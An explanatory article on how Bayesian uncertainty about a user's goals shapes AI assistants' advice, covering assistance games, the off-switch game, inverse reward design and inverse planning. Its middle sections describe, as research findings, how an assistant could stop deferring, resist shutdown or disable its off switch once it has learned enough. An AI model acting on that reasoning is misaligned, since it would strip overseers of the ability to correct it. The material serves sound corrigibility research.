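# How modelling uncertainty about users can keep AI assistants from giving overconfident advice

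## What does it mean for an assistant to be uncertain about its user?

To help a user, an AI assistant needs some idea of what the user wants and what the user believes, which may be false. It can observe neither directly, so it has to infer both from the user's words and actions. A Bayesian assistant assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the user, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses what to say by its average benefit across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. A simpler design picks the most plausible reading of a request and answers as though that reading were certain.

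### Facts about the world and facts about the user

An assistant may be unsure whether a share fund will rise next year, and also whether the person asking will need the money before it does. Better financial data reduces the first doubt but not the second, which arises because the person left something out of the question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification and argue that developers cannot train it away, because even a model that could answer every well-defined question correctly would still meet users who supply too little information. Their example is someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite a count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a large collection of Google queries. They note that an assistant may respond poorly by filling the gap with its own assumption and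 not telling the user that the answer depends on it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) lists failure to understand the user's intent among the common sources of dissatisfaction with AI systems.

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty about what a user means is epistemic (reducible by learning more) or aleatoric (irreducible). Unlike a program that cannot ask questions, a chatbot may be able to learn what the user means with a single question. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) therefore counts ambiguous intent as reducible, and objects to work that calls it aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as aleatoric but gives it a separate name, specification uncertainty.

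Researchers disagree about what to call the different kinds of uncertainty, but how to reduce each kind matters more. Vashurin and colleagues divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts. Clarification from the user reduces the specification part, and a better model reduces the epistemic part. The third part is randomness that neither can reduce, and the assistant can avoid it only by declining to answer. They tested this scheme on 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous, by checking how well each quantity ranked ambiguous questions above clear ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With a small Gemma language model, total uncertainty scored 0.52 and the specification part 0.66. On a second set, which paired intact questions with damaged versions, the gap was much narrower, with total uncertainty at 0.74 and the specification part at 0.78. A single confidence figure can therefore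 miss uncertainty about the user almost entirely, though a score of 0.66 isn't reliable either. The tests also use a fairly narrow sense of intent, such as which race a person means when asking who won "the race". A question about savings can be clear and still leave out what the money is for.

### A question about savings

Suppose a user asks where to put some money and says nothing more. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting long-term growth and 0.3 to the user needing the money within a year. It can recommend a share fund or a savings account. The table gives the value to the user of each recommendation under each goal, in arbitrary units. These values average over what markets might do, so they already account for uncertainty about the world, and the assistant's facts are correct.

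| Recommendation | Goal: long-term growth (probability 0.7) | Goal: money needed within a year (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund | +10 | −30 | −2 |
| Savings account | +3 | +5 | 3.6 |

An assistant that assumes the more likely goal looks only at the growth column, where the fund scores 10 and the account scores 3, and recommends the fund. An assistant that considers both goals computes each option's expected utility by weighting its value under each goal by the probability of that goal and adding the results. The fund gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the account gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, so it recommends the account. Over a hundred such users, recommending the fund suits seventy of them but does net harm, with a total utility of −200 compared with +360 for the account.

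The fund is ahead by 7 if the user wants growth, but behind by 35, five times as much, if the user needs the money soon. It is therefore the better recommendation only if growth is at least five times as probable as needing the money soon, which means a probability of at least five sixths, or about 0.833. At 0.7, the assistant has a fair guess that the user wants growth, but is not sure enough to recommend the fund.

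Advice is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than the assistant's evidence about the world or the user supports. Recommending the fund without qualification is overconfident here, even if every statement about the fund is accurate and the user turns out to be saving for retirement. Advice is misleading, whether true or false, when it makes the user's beliefs less accurate or makes them seem better supported than they are. Overconfident advice is often misleading, since a user who hears an unqualified recommendation may reasonably infer that the assistant had grounds for thinking it suitable. However, accurate but one-sided figures can mislead without overstating anything, and an overconfident recommendation does not mislead a user who discounts it.

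We cannot rely on users to do that discounting. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions alone and then discussed them with an assistant. In the final round, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Participants started that round with an average confidence of 95%, yet they came to agree with the assistant 29% of the time, and their confidence moved 29 percentage points towards the wrong answer. The questions had correct answers that people could in principle know, so the result applies to errors about the world. The experiment did not test how readily people notice that advice rests on a wrong guess about themselves.

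### Where the probabilities come from

The figure of 0.7 is a prior, the assistant's probability for a hypothesis before it takes account of new evidence. The probability after the evidence is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) × P(θ) / P(e)

Here e is what the user said or did, P(θ) is the prior for a goal θ, and P(θ | e) is its posterior. P(e | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that the user would have said or done this if θ were the goal. P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the goals under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add to one.

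Suppose the user adds, "I'd like it to earn something," and, for illustration, that a long-term saver would say this with probability 0.6 and someone who needs the money soon with probability 0.4. The posterior for growth is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78. The remark raises the probability, but the account remains the better recommendation. To raise the probability past 0.833, a remark would have to be at least 2.14 times as probable from a long-term saver as from someone who needs the money soon, and this one is only 1.5 times as probable.

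The 0.6 and 0.4 are part of the user model, the assistant's assumptions about how goals and beliefs lead a user to speak and act. A posterior is only as accurate as these assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting, including what they would have done with a different goal. To give advice, the assistant must also make assumptions about how the user will respond. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats advice as the assistant's own action, which the user can ignore, so the assistant has to predict what the user will do after hearing it. In that model, the assistant can't directly observe the user's biases or goals.

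*Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prior drawn from other people's behaviour from one built on a long record of the same person. It describes a home assistant that adjusts the lights unasked in a situation it has met many times, but only suggests the change in a new one, even when the predicted preference is equally strong. It is a vision paper and reports no experiment. For a single choice with fixed pay-offs, the source of the prior makes no difference, because a probability of 0.7 gives the same expected utilities whether it comes from population statistics or personal history. The source matters once the assistant can ask or wait, because one more observation can shift an estimate based on other people much further than one based on a long personal record. Some of the remaining uncertainty may also be permanent, because a person may have no fixed preference for the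 assistant to discover.

The probabilities deserve trust if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the statements prove true. Among users to whom a well-calibrated assistant assigns a 0.7 probability of wanting growth, about seven in ten do want it. Such an assistant can still give overconfident advice if it speaks as if the 0.7 were 1. Poor calibration can also make the averaging give the wrong answer. If the assistant reported 0.9 where 0.7 was warranted, the fund would come out at 6 and the account at 3.2, so the averaging would wrongly favour the fund. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes as a recurring caveat in its field that agents built on language models tend to be systematically overconfident.

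### Origins of the approach

The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* summarises the core rule of orthodox decision theory as preferring, under uncertainty, the option with the greatest expected, or average, value. Abraham Wald brought this kind of reasoning to statistics in the 1940s by treating the choice of an estimate or a test as a decision with a penalty for being wrong. Leonard Savage, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the Bayesian version over the next two decades. By 1998 Horvitz and colleagues were using Bayesian reasoning to judge from a user's actions in a spreadsheet program whether the user needed help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) turned such one-off designs into a general model, in which the assistant sees everything except the user's goal and takes the action with the lowest expected burden on the user. It does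 nothing when it expects no intervention to help. Twelve computer science students tried the model in a cooking game with eight recipes. One version of the assistant cut the actions they had to perform by 64%. Another cut them by only 54%, because it tended to wait until one dish was far likelier than the rest.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as what is now called an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share an objective that only the user knows. Fern and colleagues had treated the user as part of the environment, but in this game the user is a second player, who may accept a worse result now to teach the assistant something. The paper proves that the best joint strategy can depend on only the current situation and the assistant's posterior over θ. In its office-supplies example, a robot can make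 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the robot thinks the user is equally likely to value only paperclips or only staples, the mixed batch is worth 50 on average and either full batch 45. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, worked with a much larger assistance game, training an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. They present this as an alternative to the usual training on human ratings of answers, which they think discourages clarifying questions and hedged replies. A program can score a house block by block, which nobody can do for a person's reasons for saving.

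In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from tasks to thinking. They propose "thought partners", systems that understand the user, that the user can understand, and that share with the user an adequate understanding of the world. Understanding the user includes understanding that person's goals, possibly false beliefs, and limits of time and attention. They propose building these models of the person explicitly, in Bayesian form, instead of hoping that they emerge from training on more text. One of their examples, WatChat, infers what misconception about a programming language would make a programmer find a result surprising, then explains the result in a way that corrects the misconception. Collins and colleagues expect the Bayesian approach to help systems avoid overconfidence. They cite earlier work to support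 this, because their paper proposes a research programme and reports no trial of its own. They add that the same inferences that let an assistant help someone can be used to mislead, surveil or manipulate them.

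## Why does uncertainty about goals make an assistant more careful?

In the savings example, averaging over two possible goals changed the advice because the share fund would badly hurt a user who needed the money soon. The assistant had to choose between two recommendations itself. When it can leave the decision to the user, who knows the goal, it has another reason to be careful. The strength of that reason depends on how much the assistant still has to learn and how reliably the user chooses.

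### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assistance game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour.) Its formal definition has the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for each player, x for the user and a for the assistant
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, x, a), which give the chance of each next state
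- a set of possible goals θ and a single reward function R(s, x, a; θ)
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the goal
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a goal θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the user sees θ. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward R, and the world moves to a new state. They try to maximize the expected sum of γᵗR over the rounds t. The savings question is a one-round game of this kind, with two goals, prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the values in the earlier table as rewards.

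Because the assistant and the user receive the same reward, the assistant gains nothing by pursuing any aim except the user's. Learning about θ helps the assistant choose actions that earn more reward, so the designer doesn't need to reward learning separately. The definition makes two strong assumptions, that the user knows θ exactly and that θ never changes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the user. The user knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the assistant off. The table shows the value to the user in each case.

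| Assistant's move | User's choice: switch off | User's choice: allow |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A user who chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Before the user decides, the assistant values waiting at the average of this quantity, E[max(U, 0)]. If the assistant decides alone, it can act, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch off, which is worth 0. Its best result is then max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average cannot fall below either alternative:

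E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the assistant would otherwise have acted, the gain is the expected harm that the user prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain is the expected benefit of the actions that the user allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is the user's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

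If the user's choice did not depend on U, the assistant would learn nothing about U from it. Suppose the user allowed the action at random, with probability p. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting would never beat the better of those two options. The assistant therefore has a reason to wait only if it models the user's decisions as depending on what the user wants.

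The size of the gain depends on how uncertain the assistant is. If its distribution over U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Take a mean of 1, so that the assistant expects the action to help. With a standard deviation of 2, there is a 31% chance that the action would do harm. Waiting is worth 0.691 + 0.704, or about 1.40, compared with 1 for acting at once, so it gains about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2%, and waiting gains only about 0.004. The best guess about U is the same in both cases, but only the less certain assistant has much reason to consult the user.

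### Users who choose wrongly

So far the user has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the user picks the wrong option with probability ε, whatever the value of U. Deferral, which means leaving the decision to the user, is then worth

(1 − ε) × E[max(U, 0)] + ε × E[min(U, 0)]

The second term covers the mistakes, in which the user allows harmful actions and blocks useful ones. With mean 1 and standard deviation 2, E[min(U, 0)] is 1 − 1.396 = −0.396, so deferral is worth 1.396 − 1.791ε. It beats acting at once, which is worth 1, only while ε is below 0.396/1.791, or about 0.22. The same calculation for other standard deviations, with the mean still at 1, gives these results:

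| Standard deviation of U | Gain from deferring to a perfect user | Error rate above which deferral stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.396 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.145 | 35% |

An assistant that is nearly sure of its advice should therefore act without the user even if the user is wrong only one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

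The paper's own analysis of imperfect users assumes that mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. If U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferral equals σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C). Here π is the probability that the user allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the user's choices follow U. The second is the expected loss from overruling if it were unrelated to U. Because mistakes about close calls do little harm, such a user can make more mistakes than the table allows before deferral stops being worthwhile.

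Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the normal distribution and the particular pattern of mistakes. They prove that the assistant's best move depends on only five numbers. One is the probability that the action is good for the user. Two others are its average value when it is good and its average value when it is bad. The remaining two are the probabilities that the user chooses correctly in each of those cases. It follows that deferral beats acting at once when

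P(user stops a bad action) × expected loss > P(user stops a good action) × expected gain

where the expected loss is E[max(−U, 0)] and the expected gain is E[max(U, 0)]. The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. In the case with standard deviation 2, a user who never blocks a good action but catches only half of the bad ones still makes deferral worth about 0.20 more than acting. A user who catches every bad action but blocks 30% of the good ones makes it slightly worse than acting. A user who agrees to everything does no harm by comparison, but deferring to that user protects nobody, because the outcome is the same as if the assistant had acted alone.

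Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken user as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that the assistant in that model never learns the user's preferences. In their version, the user first sends a message containing some preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The assistant computes a posterior over the user's utility function and then implements a new option, keeps the existing one, or defers. The user compares options with some random error. The proofs cover four cases:

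| | Assistant certain of the user's utility | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses perfectly | Deferral is never worse than deciding alone | Deferral is always best |
| User makes random errors | Deferral is never best | Deferral is best if its expected value is higher |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible user, but it isn't sufficient. The result in the top left cell holds only if communicating places no burden on the user. Otherwise, an assistant that is certain of the user's goals never defers, however well the user chooses. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences. As the proof implied, an assistant never deferred if it kept only the single most probable utility function, which they say a standard neural network would do. More usefully, three ways of approximating the posterior,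 from crude to precise, led to similar decisions, so an assistant can benefit from even a rough estimate of its own uncertainty. All of these results assume that the user and assistant share a prior, which the researchers consider unlikely in real applications.

In the savings example, deferring would mean explaining both products and letting the user choose. A user who chooses correctly gets the fund for long-term growth and the account for money needed soon, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for simply recommending the account. Each percentage point of error lowers this average by about 0.15, so deferring remains better until the user errs about 32% of the time. The user knows the goal better than the assistant does but probably knows less about share funds. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases like this, in which each side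 sees only part of the situation. An assistant can always defer to a perfectly rational user who knows everything relevant, but it has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the user observes. Between these extremes, the obvious remedies can have the opposite effect, and giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) separately proves that an assistant in this kind of game will follow shutdown requests if four conditions hold, including that the user never requests a shutdown without need and that the assistant knows what the user has observed.

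Uncertainty encourages an assistant to defer, but making it less certain than its evidence warrants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation with an assistant that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Exaggerating the assistant's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but the customer got the most value when that uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss from exaggeration was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from. These results support keeping the assistant's uncertainty accurate, since an assistant that doubted everything equally would be safe but of little use.

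### Why averaging does not guarantee caution

Everything above assumes that the assistant can get further input from the user. When it cannot, uncertainty affects its choice only through averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a version of the assistance game in which the assistant first watches the user and then acts alone. When it acts alone, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ, which describes the user's preferences, equalled its average under the posterior. In their office-supplies example, θ is the weight the user places on paperclips relative to staples. Suppose the user's behaviour shows only that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The assistant then behaves as it would if it knew that θ was 1/6, and makes 90 staples.

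An expected-utility maximiser can therefore take a serious risk. At a 0.9 probability of long-term growth, the share fund has a higher expected utility than the savings account. An assistant that must recommend one of them will choose the fund, even if it has correctly calculated that one user in ten will lose 30.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, addressed this problem for robots whose designers write down an incomplete goal. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava and never mentions lava in the reward. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through lava when it meets some. The proposed robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted, in light of the places where she tested it. The likelihood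 of a written reward w̃, if the true reward is w, is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward under w])

The expectation is over the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environment, and β represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. The formula means that Alice probably wrote a reward that worked well where she tested it. There was no lava there, so she was equally likely to write that reward whatever she thinks of lava. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, an account of a 2017 machine-learning conference, explains that the robot therefore treats lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely.

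This posterior alone does not make the robot cautious. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, and by the same amounts, its average value is zero, so an expected-utility maximiser will still take the shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which avoids options whose value varies widely across the hypotheses. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to compute such a plan. The planner draws a sample of possible rewards from the posterior and maximises the worst result in the sample, either for each state separately or for a whole path. Alternatively, it can compare each state with a familiar baseline.

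In the simulations, robots that combined the inference with risk-averse planning avoided the lava, even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had to reason from raw features of the terrain. In another test, when two sensors that had always agreed during training began to disagree, the robot went to a target on which both still agreed. These were small grid worlds designed around a known hazard, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help elsewhere. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to ground robots, which learn the value of terrain from human demonstrations and avoid terrain types whose value remains highly uncertain.

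In the savings example, a strict worst-case rule compares −30 for the fund with +3 for the account, so it recommends the account unless a growth goal is certain. When the probability of a growth goal is 0.999, this gives up nearly 7 units of expected benefit to guard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a short-term goal. Sampling goals from the posterior makes the rule less extreme. A sample of ten goals includes at least one short-term goal about 65% of the time when the probability of a growth goal is 0.9, but only 1% of the time when it is 0.999. The sample size, which someone has to choose, therefore partly determines how cautious the assistant is.

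If the −30 already reflects how badly the loss would hurt the user, adding risk aversion counts the same harm twice. This is a sound objection if the probabilities are correct. The better reason for risk-averse planning is that the probabilities may be wrong, especially in situations unlike those in which the assistant gathered its evidence, as with the lava.

### The problem of fully updated deference

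In the off-switch game, the user's decision is the only source of further information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because an assistant with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this point into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant defers because it still has something to learn from the user. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has that reason to defer, and it acts on its final estimate of the goal even if that estimate is wrong. An assistant that expects to reach this point also has a reason to resist shutdown now, since shutdown would prevent it from learning the rest and acting on it.

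The first half of the objection follows from the earlier figures. As the standard deviation fell from 2 to 0.5, the user error rate at which deferral stopped being worthwhile fell from 22% to 0.4%. An assistant with no uncertainty would not defer to a user who made any mistakes at all. An assistant can also stop deferring while it is still uncertain. If no available evidence could settle its doubts, it averages over them and acts on the result, as in the office-supplies example.

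Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that Yudkowsky's objection assumes an assistant that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave no probability to anything better. He said that an assistant with a reasonable prior would gradually converge on the right goal, and meanwhile would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior left out the true goal, he added, it might include one close enough to deliver 99.9% of the achievable value, and people would then probably still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also argued that any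 learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on an average goal far from what people value.

Russell also applied the off-switch argument to resisting shutdown in order to learn more. Continuing to observe is an action, and it might use scarce resources or get in someone's way. Unless the assistant is certain what the user would decide, it should therefore propose to continue and let the user stop it. This argument holds if the user chooses perfectly. With a fallible user, though, an assistant that expects to learn a lot by continuing may judge that the risk of a mistaken shutdown outweighs the benefit of consulting the user, as it might for any other action.

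Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. The objection does depend on that possibility. If the prior includes the true goal, the user model is right and the evidence is sufficient, Russell's reply is convincing: an assistant that has finished learning knows what the user wants, and its refusal to defer to a mistaken user serves that user. But people want an assistant to accept correction largely because its design may contain errors, and an assistant with a badly wrong model stops deferring for the same reasons as one with a correct model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a programming error in the reward model removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The objection therefore refutes the claim that uncertainty about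 goals guarantees lasting deference, but not the weaker claim that an assistant with much left to learn has good reason to consult the user.

The modest claim covers most advice. An assistant answering a stranger's question about savings, for example, knows little about that person. The objection matters more for an assistant with years of records on one user, because the assumption that θ never changes then becomes important. Someone who loses a job may suddenly need money they had put aside for retirement. An assistant whose user model treats the goal as fixed grows steadily more certain and consults the user less, even after the goal has changed. If the model allows for such changes, old evidence gradually counts for less, so the assistant always has something left to ask.

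Other researchers have tried to make an assistant defer without relying on what it has yet to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five standard conditions for corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown, across a broad class of environments that includes ones in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that the safety objectives rule out certain actions before the task reward is considered. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, and combines this with incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Deference of this kind can last after the assistant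 stops learning, but it also applies when the user is wrong, so a car built to obey every stop command would obey one from a toddler.

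## How does an assistant infer what a user wants?

In the examples so far, we mostly assumed the probabilities of a user's goals. The usual way to infer them from what a user says or does is inverse planning, which means finding the goals that would best explain the user's actions. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it.

### Inverse planning step by step

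The assistant does the following:

1. List the goals the user might have and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, predict how a user with that goal would behave.
3. Compare these predictions with what the user did, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. Choose the response with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities.

Predicting behaviour requires an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. If the assistant assumed that users never make mistakes, a single slip could reduce the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again. Laidlaw and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality as a common model of people who choose well but not perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational user takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

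P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(action; θ))

Here Q(action; θ) is the value of the action to a user with goal θ. The assistant turns the right-hand side into a probability by dividing it by the sum of the same expression over all actions the user could have taken.

The number β sets how reliably the user picks the better action. If one of two actions is worth 1 unit more than the other, a user with β at 0 chooses at random, a user with β at 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and a user with β at 3 picks it 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the user always picks the best action and chooses evenly among any that tie for best. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so a figure for β means little without the units of value.

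β also determines how much the assistant learns from each action. Suppose a user takes an action that is 1 unit better than the alternative under one goal and 1 unit worse under another. The action is then e^β times as probable under the first goal. That ratio is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3, so an assistant that sets β too high will draw a confident conclusion from a careless choice. The assistant need not settle on one value. It can put a prior on β and infer it together with the goal, so that erratic behaviour lowers its estimate of the user's reliability.

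### What "I want it to grow" tells the assistant

The same method works for words if the assistant treats speaking as an action. In the earlier example, a user asks where to put some savings, and the assistant's prior is 0.7 that they want long-term growth and 0.3 that they need the money within a year. This time the user adds, "I want it to grow." Suppose a long-term saver would say this with probability 0.9, and someone who needs the money soon with probability 0.6. The Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities if β times the advantage of saying it over leaving it out is about 2.2 for the long-term saver and 0.4 for the other user.

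Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for growth and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the short-term goal. The posterior for growth is 0.63 / 0.81, which is 7/9 or about 0.78. The expected utilities are then:

- share fund: 7/9 × 10 − 2/9 × 30 = 1.11
- savings account: 7/9 × 3 + 2/9 × 5 = 3.44

The account is still the better recommendation. Most people who need their money soon would also like it to grow, so the remark is only weak evidence about which goal the user has. A long-term saver is 1.5 times as likely to make it as someone who needs the money soon. The ratio is the same for the vaguer "I'd like it to earn something", so the posterior is also the same. An assistant that took the remark at face value would recommend the fund instead, because the user asked for growth.

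If the user made both remarks, the assistant might multiply by 1.5 twice. That would raise the probability of growth to 0.84, just above the 0.833 threshold at which the fund becomes the better choice. But multiplying twice is valid only if the remarks are independent given the user's goal. These two mean nearly the same thing, so a user who has made one is likely to make the other whatever the goal, and the assistant would be counting the same evidence twice.

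### Combining actions with instructions

An assistant that works alongside a user can hear instructions and watch what the user does. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that infers the user's goal from both at once. In one of their puzzles, the user asks for a red key when three are available. CLIPS works out which gem the user is probably heading for, and therefore which key they mean.

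CLIPS assumes that the user plans for both partners, carries out their own part, and sometimes describes some of the plan aloud. For each candidate goal, a planning program estimates the effort needed to reach it after each possible action, and the Boltzmann formula turns those estimates into probabilities, with actions that require less effort more likely. To predict what the user might say, CLIPS takes the next few actions in the plan, keeps the important ones, such as unlocking a door, and puts a small random selection into a formal command. A language model given a few examples then estimates how likely a person is to express that command in the user's words. Several commands could produce the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up the probabilities over all of them.

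Every goal starts with the same probability. After each step, CLIPS multiplies the weight of each combination of goal and plan by the probability, given that combination, of the user's action and anything the user said. It then rescales the weights to add to one. It leaves out its own actions. Otherwise, if it had not yet acted, it might treat its inactivity as part of the user's plan and infer that the user wanted something that required no help.

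For each action it could take, CLIPS then estimates the remaining cost under each plan it has inferred, weights these costs by the plans' probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest total. This is the expected-utility rule with costs in place of benefits. When a user asks the assistant to unlock a red door and there are two, CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem because, like the savings account, it is a reasonable choice under either goal.

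The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld puzzles, each with four possible gems, and 25 problems in a simulated home. For some of the puzzles, they also asked 100 people to judge the user's goal and the best way to help. The table shows the puzzle results. Precision is the share of the chosen help that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct help that was chosen.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length compared with CLIPS |
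|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction-following | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V, a multimodal language model | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | not measured |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | not measured |

With four gems, a guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the user's actions alone revealed little. The instruction alone gave the true goal a probability of 0.55, and adding the actions raised it to 0.74. In the simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from instructions alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In one of those problems, the user puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that it should bring three of each.

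CLIPS chose the right help far more often than it identified the goal with confidence, because several goals often called for the same help. Its judgments matched people's closely, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for kinds of help. But the people in the study only judged the problems. The user CLIPS helped was a program that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, so the figures for plan length show how efficient CLIPS is when its user model is right. The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current language models, because GPT-4V was an early system and was given only the last frame of each animation and no worked examples.

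CLIPS has to check every goal, plan and command it considers, which is feasible for four gems or a dozen household tasks but not for much larger sets. It also cannot ask questions. It evaluates each action as though the goal would become clear immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to acting to gather information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a future version should account for what it might learn when it plans.

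### When there are too many goals to list

The building game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed has too many possible houses to check one by one, so their assistant, AssistanceZero, predicts the block at each position instead. Its neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the probability of each of ten block types, including air, at every position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The network also predicts the user's next action. A search program then simulates possible sequences of moves, drawing the user's moves from these predictions and giving each outcome its average score over the possible block types.

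A correct block scores +1 and an incorrect one −1, so placing a block improves the expected immediate score whenever the block is more likely right than wrong. A builder can undo a wrong block with one more action, so an assistant in this game can guess more freely than one recommending the share fund, which required a probability of five sixths.

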